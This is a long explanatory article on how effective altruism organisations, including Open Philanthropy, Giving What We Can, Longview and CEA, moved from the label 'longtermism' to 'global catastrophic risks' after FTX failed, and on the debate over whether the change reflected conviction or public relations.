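# How effective altruism organisations moved away from the word "longtermism" after FTX, 2022–2024

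## What did longtermism mean to effective altruism organisations before FTX failed?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members give money or choose careers to address problems as different as malaria, factory farming, pandemics and the dangers of advanced AI. Many, but not all, also accept longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. That definition follows *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

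In 2022 EA organisations used the word "longtermism" in the names of teams and funds and helped to publicise MacAskill's book. That November FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of the movement's largest donors, went bankrupt. By the end of 2023 several organisations had renamed teams, funds and events after global catastrophic risks or AI. How much they gave up by doing so depends on what the word had meant to them. They had used it for at least two things: a philosophical claim, and a particular set of projects and their funding.

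### The claim, and two kinds of risk

The philosophical claim starts from the number of people who could live in the future. If humanity lasts another million years, with 100 million births a year, 100 trillion people will be born, compared with about eight billion alive now. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 8,000 present lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the probability) and make 100 million future lives possible, so nearly all of the expected benefit would go to future people.

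Many people in the movement reject or distrust that second figure. Some hold a person-affecting view, roughly that an act can be good only if it is good for somebody who will exist anyway, so they see no value in bringing extra people into existence. Other critics accept that future people count but doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of an action centuries ahead. Both groups can still want to prevent a pandemic or an AI disaster for the sake of the eight billion people alive today, so a person can work on causes that longtermists favour without being a longtermist.

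An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity would recover, though definitions vary. If an engineered virus killed one person in ten, the roughly 800 million deaths would be a global catastrophe by any standard, but the survivors could rebuild, and the population might recover in a century or two. If the virus killed everyone, the catastrophe would also be existential. The second outcome is ten times worse than the first if we count only people alive today, and more than a hundred thousand times worse if we count the 100 trillion future people. A longtermist therefore has a much stronger reason to keep the two terms apart than somebody who cares mainly about the living.

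### The organisations and their legal host

Several of the organisations discussed here were not separate legal entities in 2022. Their fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities in the UK and the US, which means that they operated under EV's charitable status and EV was legally responsible for their money and staff. Each project kept its own leadership and strategy. EV began in 2011 as an umbrella for two young projects and was then called the Centre for Effective Altruism. The present Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a project within EV that runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum and supports local groups. In older documents, "CEA" may refer to either.

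EV's two original projects were 80,000 Hours, which researches and advises on careers that address pressing world problems, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities. By November 2022 EV housed eleven named projects and three individual researchers. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants, was one of the projects added after the first two.

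Most of the money came from outside EV. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of EA-related work on catastrophic risk. It exists mainly to spend the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. EV's British charity still depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding in 2025, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). A change in Open Philanthropy's vocabulary therefore mattered to organisations it did not run.

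In 2021, when Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger to share the chief executive's job with Holden Karnofsky, it divided its work into "longtermism", under Karnofsky, and "Global Health and Wellbeing", under Berger. Open Philanthropy said that Berger's side gave more weight to evidence and track record, and expected results that people could recognise within about ten years. Karnofsky's side took on problems where the evidence was thin and some key premises might stay unclear for decades. Berger's team judged grants by how much health or wellbeing they would add worldwide, and Karnofsky's by how much they raised the probability of a long-lasting, positive future.

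Open Philanthropy, a major EA funder, had previously called Berger's half "near-termist". More than a year before FTX failed, it dropped that label but kept the name "longtermism". It made the change partly because "near-termist" gave the false impression that the work did not value future generations.

### How prominent the word was in 2022

Longtermist causes featured prominently in EA's public material well before the book. Critics on the EA Forum pointed out that from late 2017 to early 2021 the movement's main website, effectivealtruism.org, carried at least three articles on longtermist or AI causes and none on global poverty. Another critic noted that three of the five sections on causes in the eight-week introductory course for students were longtermist. CEA's director at the time accepted some of the criticism and apologised for several of the choices, but replied that most of the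 examples dated from 2017 and 2018. He wanted CEA's content to reflect the range of expert opinion on causes, and his best guess was that 70 to 80 per cent of that opinion leaned towards longtermist or existential-risk work.

Before 2022, most EA organisations made little effort to attract journalists, and CEA's advice about the press was mostly cautionary. In 2022, staff at CEA, Open Philanthropy and the Forethought Foundation, a research project within EV, worked with a communications firm to prepare for the attention they expected from the movement's growing budgets and from *What We Owe the Future*. They said they wanted EA to be described accurately, a broader aim than promoting longtermism, but they planned to use the book's publication as the occasion.

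An attendee at EA Global London, CEA's conference, reported that an email to everybody promoted the book and that the conference pass came with free bookmarks for it. To the attendee, it looked as if CEA was pushing longtermism. Another forum user replied that CEA would have promoted any book by a founder of the movement. That is probably true, but the effect on a newcomer is much the same. Some forum posts that year already advised against leading with longtermism.

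The book came out in August, the same month that Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy launched the Longtermism Fund, which Longview later renamed. The two organisations expected longtermism to become much more mainstream, especially with the book coming out, and wanted to offer its readers something to do. They thought that for most people this would be donating.

EA already had a fund for this area, the Long-Term Future Fund, but it specialised in small and medium grants to individuals and new organisations, many of which made sense only to people who knew the field. The new fund was to support larger organisations. Longview would choose the grants about once a quarter and explain each in terms an outsider could follow. One supporter welcomed it as the less "weird" option. The founders' model for success was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that moves hundreds of millions of dollars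 a year with the help of more than a hundred thousand donors. The fund was thus the one product in this field that the founders had designed for the general public, and they put "Longtermism" in its name, presumably because they thought the word would attract donors.

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to back ambitious projects for improving humanity's long-term prospects. It gave more than $190 million in nine months, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* The grants went to work on AI, shelters against biological weapons, infrastructure for the aftermath of a catastrophe, and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Observers expected the fund to supply as much as 40 per cent of all longtermist grants in effective altruism that year.

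Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had estimated the year before that EA donors gave about $420 million annually, with a tenth going to biosecurity and another tenth to risks from AI. That comes to about $84 million a year for the two main longtermist causes. The Future Fund, a new donor, had given more than twice that sum in less than a year, though the comparison is rough because it also funded other things.

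### The collapse, and why it stuck to longtermism

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried's fortune, $26 billion in March, fell to almost nothing. The Future Fund's team, including its adviser MacAskill, had resigned the day before the filing over fears that the company "may have engaged in deception or dishonesty". MacAskill wrote on Twitter that he was outraged if there had been deception and misuse of funds, and he blamed himself for having fallen for it. He also pointed to earlier warnings by EA writers, some of them in his own book, against doing wrong for a good end. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

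FTX's failure hurt longtermist projects more than other parts of effective altruism, mainly because they had been counting on Bankman-Fried for a large share of their income. GiveWell directed $529 million to its recommended charities in 2021, mostly for global health, without needing his money. Open Philanthropy, the obvious alternative funder, paused most new longtermist commitments on 10 November, and Karnofsky said that it would set a higher bar for grants afterwards. This was partly because a fall in the shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had cut Moskovitz's wealth from $21 billion to $12 billion in a year. Karnofsky still expected longtermist work to grow.

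Personal ties also linked longtermism to FTX. MacAskill was longtermism's best-known advocate, had published a book about it that summer, and had advised the fund that had just dissolved. According to Inside Philanthropy, he had also encouraged the young Bankman-Fried years earlier to earn as much as he could in order to give it away. The same article called Bankman-Fried EA's biggest proponent of longtermism, although his role had mostly been to fund it. Readers who first encountered the word that November encountered it in connection with him.

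Inside Philanthropy also predicted that donors would wonder how people who had misjudged their main funder could claim to foresee the distant future. This is a weak argument against longtermism, because the moral standing of future people does not depend on anyone's ability to judge a funder. It is a stronger argument against the forecasters' credibility, which a movement asking for money on thin evidence most needed.

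The article went on to describe the AI danger as a takeover that might or might not happen 500 years from now. Few people funding AI safety had anything so remote in mind, and many thought the danger could arrive within decades. The name "longtermism" made this misreading easy, and would have done so even if FTX had survived.

### What happened to Effective Ventures

EV suffered the most direct institutional damage. On 19 November 2022 its British charity, EV UK, reported to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. Two of its trustees had roles in Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and the other, MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The regulator opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December.

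The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) was milder than many in the movement had feared. It concluded that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly to protect the charity's funds. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX money or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. It did find weak governance. Until October 2022 new trustees had not had to disclose potential conflicts, the two men's double roles had made it unclear whom they were acting for at any given time, and the charity had not followed its financial policies or reviewed them regularly as its income grew. Both men resigned as trustees during the inquiry. A separate investigation, which EV commissioned from the law firm Mintz, found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud.

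EV's two charities also paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million of this, according to the Charity Commission, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one.

When EV announced the settlements in December 2023, it also announced a larger decision to make all of its projects independent, which it expected to take one to two years. FTX's collapse was one of several causes. EV had grown to about a dozen projects on systems built for a much smaller organisation, and in mid-2022 it had only one in-house lawyer. Its boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX failed but had carried out few of them. Because the projects were not legally separate, a scandal or lawsuit at one put the others at risk, and the events of 2022 made that risk hard to ignore. EV's British chief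 executive denied that the regulator had asked for the break-up or that EV was trying to forestall regulatory action.

Projects could leave Effective Ventures without changing their views on the long-term future. *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* gave practical reasons, such as having operations staff and governance suited to CEA's needs. Giving What We Can left on 31 August 2024 with its mission and commitments unchanged, according to *Giving What We Can is now its own legal entity*. The Centre for the Governance of AI followed in November 2024 and Forethought in February 2025. 80,000 Hours completed its exit that spring and now consists of a nonprofit company, which runs its services, and a charity, which handles donations (80,000 Hours, 2025).

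The winding down has taken longer than EV planned. Its trustees first expected the British charity to close in "2025 or beyond" and now say "2026 or beyond", according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). The house is Wytham Abbey, near Oxford, which EV bought in April 2022 as a venue for events. The £17 million behind the purchase came from Open Philanthropy, not from cryptocurrency as the headline might suggest. EV sold the house in November 2025 for £5.95 million.

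By early 2026 CEA, which had absorbed the grantmaking project EA Funds, was the last project left in EV. In *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar (2026), gave early to mid-2026 as the new target for leaving. EV UK is still a registered charity. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* lists three trustees and reports income of £12.1 million and spending of £37.5 million for the year to June 2025.

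## What did the organisations change, and what did they keep?

Effective Ventures (EV) itself appears never to have announced that it was dropping the word "longtermism". Its *EV updates* presented the plan to make its projects independent as a way to decentralise effective altruism, and EV UK, the British charity, says it does not intend to sponsor new ones. Open Philanthropy, Giving What We Can, Longview Philanthropy and CEA made the name changes. The last three were EV projects at the time, so their decisions are easily mistaken for EV's.

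On 27 November 2023, Barnes (2023) listed several new names in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* on the EA Forum and described a general shift from longtermism to global catastrophic risks over the previous six months. Two more changes followed, in 2024 and 2026.

| Who made the change | Old name | New name | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), a grantmaking team | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | By November 2023 | None on the team's own web page |
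| Giving What We Can | "Safeguarding the long-term future" or "creating a better future", a cause area | Reducing global catastrophic risks | By November 2023 | To reflect what it now recommended |
| Longview Philanthropy | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | November 2023 | Longview took full control of the fund |
| CEA | EA Global: Bay Area | EA Global: Bay Area (Global Catastrophic Risks) | February 2024 only | Funders, staff and attendees leaned that way |
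| EA Funds, by then part of CEA | Long-Term Future Fund | Transformative AI Fund, with new staff | August 2026 | The old managers were leaving |

### The new names of 2023

Open Philanthropy changed its team's name more than the team's work. In 2021 it had described this work as increasing the number of people, inside and outside effective altruism, who seek to safeguard the long-run future. Under the new name, it said the team wanted more people to try to prevent catastrophes, especially from AI and biological threats, and it still spoke of protecting the future of civilisation.

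Open Philanthropy also moved old grants into the new category. *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects* lists an $85,000 grant, awarded in July 2022 to grow the EA community, under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. The team's published total of more than $440 million across some 1,270 grants therefore presumably includes a good deal of money given under the old name. Two members of the renamed team, Rose and Bergal, continued to invite applications for effective altruism programmes and events, and for others on catastrophic risks and biosecurity.

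Open Philanthropy also renamed the side of the organisation that Karnofsky had run as "longtermism". A late 2023 newsletter advertised more than 20 jobs in its "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio", while Global Health and Wellbeing kept its name. *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that the programme "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" would become "Navigating Transformative AI", to cover its full scope and correct misconceptions about it. The vast majority of the funding was still meant to reduce catastrophic risks.

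Giving What We Can renamed a cause area "Reducing global catastrophic risks", but sources differ on its old title. The organisation's page on the cause area gives it as "Safeguarding the long-term future", while Michael Townsend, a researcher there, wrote in reply to Barnes that it had been "creating a better future". The organisation probably used both. It kept both phrases in the page's text, including a heading about why creating a better future is important.

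Townsend explained that the name changed because donors could support the same causes for different reasons. One might want to prevent human extinction for the sake of future generations, and another might think a catastrophe likely enough in the next few decades to be worth preventing for people alive today. He wanted a name that covered both, and said that Giving What We Can would still recommend charities that made sense only to a longtermist. The published case for the cause area changed less than its title. It still described these risks as largest when future generations are counted, and noted that anyone who gives future people less weight might be less interested.

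The Longtermism Fund changed its name when it changed management. Until then, Giving What We Can had written the fund's publicity and Longview had chosen the grants. In 2023 Giving What We Can began to evaluate other grantmakers, including Longview, and saw a conflict of interest in judging a fund that it also promoted. Townsend (2023) explained in *Evaluation report* that Giving What We Can had stepped back for this reason, leaving Longview in sole charge, and that it wrote to past donors about the change on 28 November. He added that the fund's grantmaking would not change materially. The conflict of interest accounts for the new management, but neither the report nor the later fund page gave a reason for dropping "Longtermism" from the name.

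The renamed fund at first kept its longtermist description. In 2024 Giving What We Can still described it as supporting organisations "working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity". By early 2026 Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* referred instead to "global security risks from emerging technologies".

Longview Philanthropy began closing its Emerging Challenges Fund in 2026. Longview said that a public fund spanning several causes needed sustained attention and that its own strength was advising major donors. It set 30 September as the deadline for donations already in progress to be included in the final round of grants. Since August 2022, more than 2,000 donors had contributed and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million, a respectable sum for a small fund but far less than GiveWell, the founders' model. These totals do not separate the fund's first fifteen months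 from the rest, so they do not show whether the new name attracted more donors than the old one.

### The working group of March 2023

Some months before these changes appeared, Open Philanthropy had asked a small group whether the movement should instead use cause-specific outreach, which means recruiting people to one problem, such as AI safety, without first presenting effective altruism or longtermism. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited his colleagues Claire Zabel and James Snowden, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross of CEA, Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours, and William MacAskill. Another Open Philanthropy employee staffed the group, so half of its eight members worked for the funder.

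The members circulated memos, gathered a little evidence on how FTX had affected EA's reputation with key audiences, and met twice. They stopped meeting partly because they found it harder than expected to identify disagreements that would change what anyone did. They then scored a list of proposals on scales from 0 to 10 in an anonymous survey.

The members answered the outreach question on a scale from 0 (using only EA framings) to 10 (presenting only the individual causes), with 5 meaning the existing balance. Most wanted a moderate shift towards individual causes and answered between 6 and 8, though one person chose 3. Several worried about cutting programmes with a good record. They agreed more strongly that a conference on existential risk or AI risk should replace at least one of CEA's three annual EA Globals, with scores from 7 to 9 and a mean of 7.9. Much of that agreement seems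 to have come from curiosity about the result, since the members were less sure that the change should be permanent.

The eight respondents rated the damage to the EA brand from FTX and associated events between 3 and 6, with a mean of 4.5, on a scale where 5 meant moderate damage and 10 catastrophic. None of them wanted to abandon the name, and all answered between 0 and 3 when asked whether people in the movement should "taboo" the term "effective altruism". But seven favoured avoiding big media campaigns about effective altruism for the foreseeable future.

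They disagreed about other proposals. Three members wanted CEA to run only cause-specific conferences and five did not, with the same split on renaming the EA Forum to something like "MoreGood". Five thought 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism or existential risk, and two disagreed. No other published question mentioned longtermism by name, and the published results contain no proposal to stop using the word.

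The group had no power to decide any of this. Many of the proposals concerned organisations its members did not run, and it planned no next steps. Open Philanthropy's longtermist team expected to spend proportionally more on building particular fields and less on building EA, but it had begun that shift independently. An organiser from EA's New York group complained that nobody in the group did the daily work of introducing newcomers to the movement. The complaint is fair, because the survey is good evidence of what a few senior people thought in the spring of 2023 but much weaker evidence of what would work on newcomers.

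### A conference on catastrophic risks

CEA had already been exploring a conference focused on catastrophic risks, partly at Open Philanthropy's prompting. Later in 2023, it announced that the next EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area would cover only global catastrophic risks and work relevant to them. The EA Global organisers said that most of their funding came from people who prioritised these risks, notably Open Philanthropy's renamed team, and that those funders were keener on a conference about them than on one about another cause. CEA had never attracted much money from donors who cared most about farm animals or global health. The organisers added that the catastrophic-risk money also kept CEA's general programmes going.

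Most of the events staff leaned towards catastrophic risks as a cause, although most were also enthusiastic about general conferences and events on other causes. The Bay Area conference had in any case always drawn mostly AI safety people. Attendees from other fields had found few colleagues there, and the organisers wanted them to know from the title what to expect.

The organisers kept the EA name because the event was a test. A new brand would have needed its own publicity and application system, and CEA might have had to replace it a year later. They also doubted that a "GCRs Global" would attract anyone who would not come to an EA Global, because the field of global catastrophic risks, as people in EA understand it, hardly existed outside EA. An AI safety conference seemed a better way to reach outsiders. Even during the change of vocabulary, then, the organisers saw "global catastrophic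 risks" as something of an insiders' category.

The organisers had also considered "EA Global (X-Risk)". Most of the advisers they polled preferred "GCRs", which the organisers thought better suited to nuclear security and to some dangers from AI and synthetic biology that might not be existential. One forum user objected that people define the term in several incompatible ways.

The more serious objection came from the head of another community-building organisation, who thought that sister organisations should run cause-specific events and that CEA should build a "big tent" around general principles. This critic considered it corrosive to put the EA Global name on an event about one part of effective altruism. An animal advocate wanted CEA to go further and replace most EA Globals with small specialist events, having found that people at the big ones mostly talked to others in their own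 field. The concerns about reputation were about the word "EA" rather than "longtermism". Some people working in Washington worried that an EA Global there would draw unwanted attention to their work, partly because "EA" had bad connotations in some political circles. The organisers were still weighing how serious those concerns were.

The conference took place on 2–4 February 2024 and had 820 attendees. Only 184, about 22 per cent, had answered the feedback survey when EA Global published the results. Respondents rated their likelihood of recommending the conference at 8.78 out of 10, against 8.54 for the previous year's Bay Area event and 8.70 for the 2023 conferences on average. They made an average of 9.05 new connections, against 9.72 in 2023. These differences are small and the response rate was low, so they are weak evidence that the conference was better or worse than earlier ones.

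Thirty-seven per cent of respondents found the event more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34 per cent found it about as valuable and 9 per cent found it less valuable. The remaining fifth had never been to a standard EA Global, so nearly half of those who could compare the two preferred the new format. But about 90 per cent of respondents thought they would more likely than not have come without the special focus, and about half put the chance at 90 per cent or higher.

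CEA dropped the focus for 2025. The EA Global team said that CEA now wanted to concentrate on principles rather than causes, and that most attendees would have come to an ordinary conference anyway. The second reason weakens the case for a specialist event, but a survey of attendees leaves out the people whom the focus put off. And because the event kept the EA name, it could not show whether a conference without that name would reach new people. The general Bay Area conference in February 2025 was the largest EA Global in the United States since 2022.

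### CEA's principles-first policy

The policy behind that decision came from Zach Robinson, who became CEA's chief executive in 2024. He stated it in his opening talk at EA Global London, which CEA published as *Three journeys for effective altruism*, and at more length on 20 August in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*. There he wrote that "EA is not AI safety; EA is not longtermism", nor is it effective giving (Robinson, 2024). CEA would prioritise promoting a way of thinking about how to help others over promoting any single answer.

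He named four principles. Scope sensitivity means caring more about saving a thousand lives than ten, and impartiality means not favouring people because they are nearby or similar to oneself. A "scout mindset" is the habit of trying to find out what is true instead of defending one's existing view. The fourth is recognising that time and money are limited, so helping with one problem leaves less for others.

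Zach Robinson argued that people who hold EA principles can change causes when the facts change, while people recruited only to make AI safe might be slow to notice the next problem. He gave the example of a friend who had tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. He began to take it seriously only after working at Open Philanthropy with people who shared his values but disagreed with him about causes. He conceded that other people might have the opposite experience, that focusing on one cause builds expertise, and that in a closely connected movement one group's scandal can damage everyone else.

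The full statement was less of a break with longtermism than a single sentence from it suggests. Robinson said CEA had historically taken a "principles-first" approach and that he did not expect big changes, although longer-serving staff disagreed about what the term had meant. The middle three weeks of CEA's introductory course still covered longtermism, the risks from AI and the idea that this may be the most important century in history. The first three weeks used examples from global health and animal welfare.

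Robinson was also open that CEA treated the causes unevenly. At the 2023 EA Global conferences, a third of the content on the three main stages was about matters common to all causes. Of the rest, 64 per cent was about existential risk (about 43 per cent of all main-stage content), 21 per cent about global health and development and 15 per cent about animal welfare. He expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

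Most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risks team. Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and CEA had to show progress on measures its funders cared about to get more funding. He hoped to find a wider range of donors. CEA also deferred to people who had thought hard about which causes matter most, and he saw a danger that this would become circular. If surveys at a meeting of EA leaders favoured existential risk, CEA might invite more people who worked on it, and the next survey would then favour it even more strongly.

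One critic on the forum compared CEA to a centre for medical studies that gets about 80 per cent of its money from people interested only in cardiology, steers students towards cardiology and devotes one of its main conferences to it. The critic argued that such a centre may do good work but should change its name. The comparison is a little unfair to CEA, which had by then returned to general conferences and did not select forum posts by cause, but it is right about the funding incentive, which Robinson himself had described.

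CEA kept to the policy. In March 2025 Zach Robinson and Oscar wrote that the board had been open to other directions while looking for a chief executive, but that CEA would neither rename itself nor become an AI organisation. Later that year CEA's chief of staff repeated the August 2024 statement and said the approach "remains the same today". Zach and Oscar's early 2026 progress report described the recommitment as the first major strategic decision of Robinson's tenure and gave no sign that CEA would reverse it.

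The Long-Term Future Fund, the older fund for small and speculative projects, kept its name through all the changes of 2023. It became part of CEA in July 2025, when CEA absorbed EA Funds. Its managers closed it in August 2026, after it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. They explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they had other work to do and that some of the grants they most wanted to make had created legal risks for CEA. They did not pass the name to a new team because donors had trusted the judgement of particular people, and they thought a new team should earn its own reputation.

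EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. The old fund's managers described their remit as broadly longtermist, but in practice they had come to fund mostly work on AI risk. The new fund makes AI its official focus. For now, it will support work on biological and nuclear threats only where they overlap with AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities and have little expertise in those areas. It will also consider a small number of grants on the possible sentience of digital minds and on how to make a future with advanced AI flourish, neither of which has to involve a catastrophe.

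## Was the change a matter of conviction or of public relations?

Several teams and funds dropped the word "longtermism" from their names within about a year after FTX failed in November 2022. The timing makes public relations the obvious explanation, but the argument for not leading with the word is older than the collapse. Two well-known writers in the movement published versions of it in early 2022, and the head of the Open Philanthropy team that later changed its name wrote hers that July.

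### The case without future generations

Neel Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, argued that two claims were enough to justify most of what EA organisations asked newcomers to do: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. Nanda worked full-time on AI safety but did not regard himself as a longtermist. He gave more weight to people alive now than to people in the distant future, and found that this made almost no difference to what he should work on. He thought newcomers were right to doubt both claims, which are strange, and that each further premise about moral philosophy risked losing them.

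The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made much the same case that April in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He had read Nanda's post but forgotten how much of it he was repeating. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. AI arriving that soon could endanger readers and everyone they know, so he saw little point in opening with the moral claims of people in the year 30,000. Alexander allowed that a longtermist might care more about slow economic growth or gradual changes in society's values, but he rarely saw longtermists working on either. He also thought that philosophers whose real motive was longtermism should say so.

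Claire Zabel had influence over the matter because she led the grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy that paid for much of the movement's recruitment. In *EA and Longtermism* (2023), she complained that people worried mainly about AI were introducing the subject through effective altruism and then longtermism. She suspected that this put off capable people who found both too abstract or too utilitarian, and doubted that anyone starting afresh would choose this route. She also felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA first while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific.

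Claire Zabel wrote "EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world" as a memo for a retreat in July 2022 and published it, lightly edited, on 2 June 2023. She wanted a medium-sized shift in recruiting for a few years, with more emphasis on existential risk and less on EA and longtermism, but rejected the idea that people should stop using the terms "EA" and "longtermism". She also conceded that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come in through EA.

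The essay was well received, though one commenter pointed out that people who depend on EA funders have a financial reason not to disagree with them in public. Another, JBentham, answered Zabel's point about honesty by suggesting that it could also be dishonest to work out how to win people over with reasons that the persuaders do not themselves find most compelling.

MacAskill had already given a different objection in his 2022 reply to Alexander: he preferred to promote goals rather than means, because means go out of date. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined out of fear for their lives might turn to something else. Others might decide that misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) was unlikely, and want to speed up AI for their own benefit. People who cared about the long-term future would have reasons not to do either.

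### What the arithmetic depends on

Suppose a project cuts the chance of everybody dying by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation. A conventional charity that saves a life for $5,000 would need $4 billion to save as many. The project is therefore more cost-effective if it costs less than $4 billion, even counting only people alive today.

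We know the population, and charity evaluators have a fair idea of the cost of saving a life, but the 0.01 points is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. If $4 billion buys a tenth of that reduction, each life costs $50,000 and the charity is much cheaper. If it buys ten times that reduction, each life costs $500. Nanda's 1 per cent does not settle this, because it is an estimate of how large the danger is, not of how much of it money can remove.

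Alexander similarly calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives, or $30 million of ordinary charity. He thought $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in the risk. Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, found this far from obvious. Counting only present lives, he roughly estimated the cost per life saved at $375 for work on AI, $1,000 for work on pandemics and $4,500 for global health. These estimates strongly favour AI over global health, but he also put animal welfare at $450 for the equivalent of a human life, and he thought many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

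In 2025, commenters on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* were still disagreeing about how much it costs to reduce existential risk. One estimated that saving a present life this way costs about $9,000 on fairly optimistic assumptions, roughly twice as much as through malaria prevention. Another supposed that $26 billion, the price of the Manhattan Project in today's money, would lower the risk by one percentage point, and calculated a cost of $325 per life. The estimates differ almost thirtyfold because the commenters assumed different returns on the money, and neither had much evidence. A person can sincerely believe that catastrophic risk deserves priority without any longtermist premise, but that belief depends on an uncertain assumption about how easy the risk is to reduce.

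### Barnes's objection and the replies

In November 2023, Tom Barnes guessed that almost the entire shift came from concern about longtermism's public image rather than a change in the organisations' views. He welcomed the additional money and people he expected the new language to bring in, and called himself only "mildly against" it. But he was bothered by how much the phrase "global catastrophic risk" leaves out.

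The new label gives no special reason to prioritise preventing a disaster that kills everybody over one that kills 99 per cent of people and lets humanity recover, although longtermists see an enormous difference between the two. It also leaves out longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes, such as reforming institutions or investing money for future philanthropists. Barnes gave the example of a world that escapes extinction but achieves only 1 per cent of its potential, where 99 times as much value would still be at stake. He added that anyone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness might think reducing these risks does harm.

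He also worried about what recruits would learn. Much as Robinson later argued for CEA, he doubted that people recruited straight into risk work would leave it if the case for it failed. He thought a change made only for publicity, while the old motive remained, was "somewhat deceptive". He wrote that the movement had gone from promoting MacAskill's book to nearly disowning the word "longtermism", and that hardly anyone had admitted this or explained why.

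Vanessa, an AI safety researcher who is not a longtermist, objected to the phrase "PR concerns" because it implied that everyone doing the work was a longtermist and talked about catastrophe only for outsiders' benefit. She had written in a comment on Zabel's essay that June that a disaster killing 99.99 per cent of people would be about as bad as extinction by her standards, since she, her children and everyone she knew would die either way. The new name describes her motive better than the old one did. Barnes asked whether impartial donors who gave longtermism almost no credence would do more good by funding this work than by funding global health or animal welfare. She said yes.

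Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can replied that the organisation's choice of name "really was not based on PR", and that Zabel's essay had helped persuade it. He finds longtermism very compelling himself and was disappointed to see others moving away from it.

Zabel said that for her, too, the change was not mostly about publicity, and pointed to her 2022 draft as evidence. She had since come to expect advanced AI sooner, which strengthened her preference for the term "GCR". The draft's date is good evidence for her account, because it shows she held the view four months before FTX failed, when longtermism was getting mostly friendly coverage. It is weaker evidence about the motives of her employer, which chose the team's new name after the collapse and gave no reason for it on the team's page.

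Neither Townsend nor Zabel said they had stopped believing in longtermism. They had concluded that the work did not depend on it and that more people would join if they did not have to accept it first. That conviction was partly about what appeals to people, so conviction and public relations overlap more than Barnes suggested. His claim that the change was "almost entirely" public relations seems too strong for Giving What We Can and for Zabel. It may be right about Longview, which gave no reason for renaming its fund.

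The forum user Arepo doubted that much of a shift was happening, because Effective Ventures' organisations still seemed to select heavily for longtermist projects and the Long-Term Future Fund was still open. Arepo would have welcomed a real shift, and thought the earlier pitch had been more dishonest. Telling people that they and everyone they know might die is misleading if you take seriously only the disasters that leave almost nobody alive, and plan to do little about a nuclear war that kills 90 per cent of people. The criticism is unfair to Nanda, who had written that the collapse of civilisation mattered to him about as much as extinction, but it is a reasonable warning to any longtermist who uses his pitch.

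Some senior people already had doubts about candour. In the working group that Open Philanthropy convened in spring 2023, six of the eight members agreed that a significant share of EA outreach understated, to a problematic degree, how far concern about existential risk motivated it. Those six rated their agreement between 6 and 8 out of 10, and the other two both answered 3. The worry was about outreach under the EA label, where a student might come for the charity evaluations and find that the organisers hoped to recruit AI safety researchers. A name like "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" describes what the money is for more candidly than "Effective Altruism Community Growth" does, but Barnes had a point that it is less candid about why some of the people giving the money care so much.

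### What the public thought of the words

If the organisations adopted the new names for publicity, they did so without knowing whether the names would work. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs surveys for EA groups, told Barnes that he knew of no study that had directly tested this. His team had done related work, but had not designed it to answer the question.

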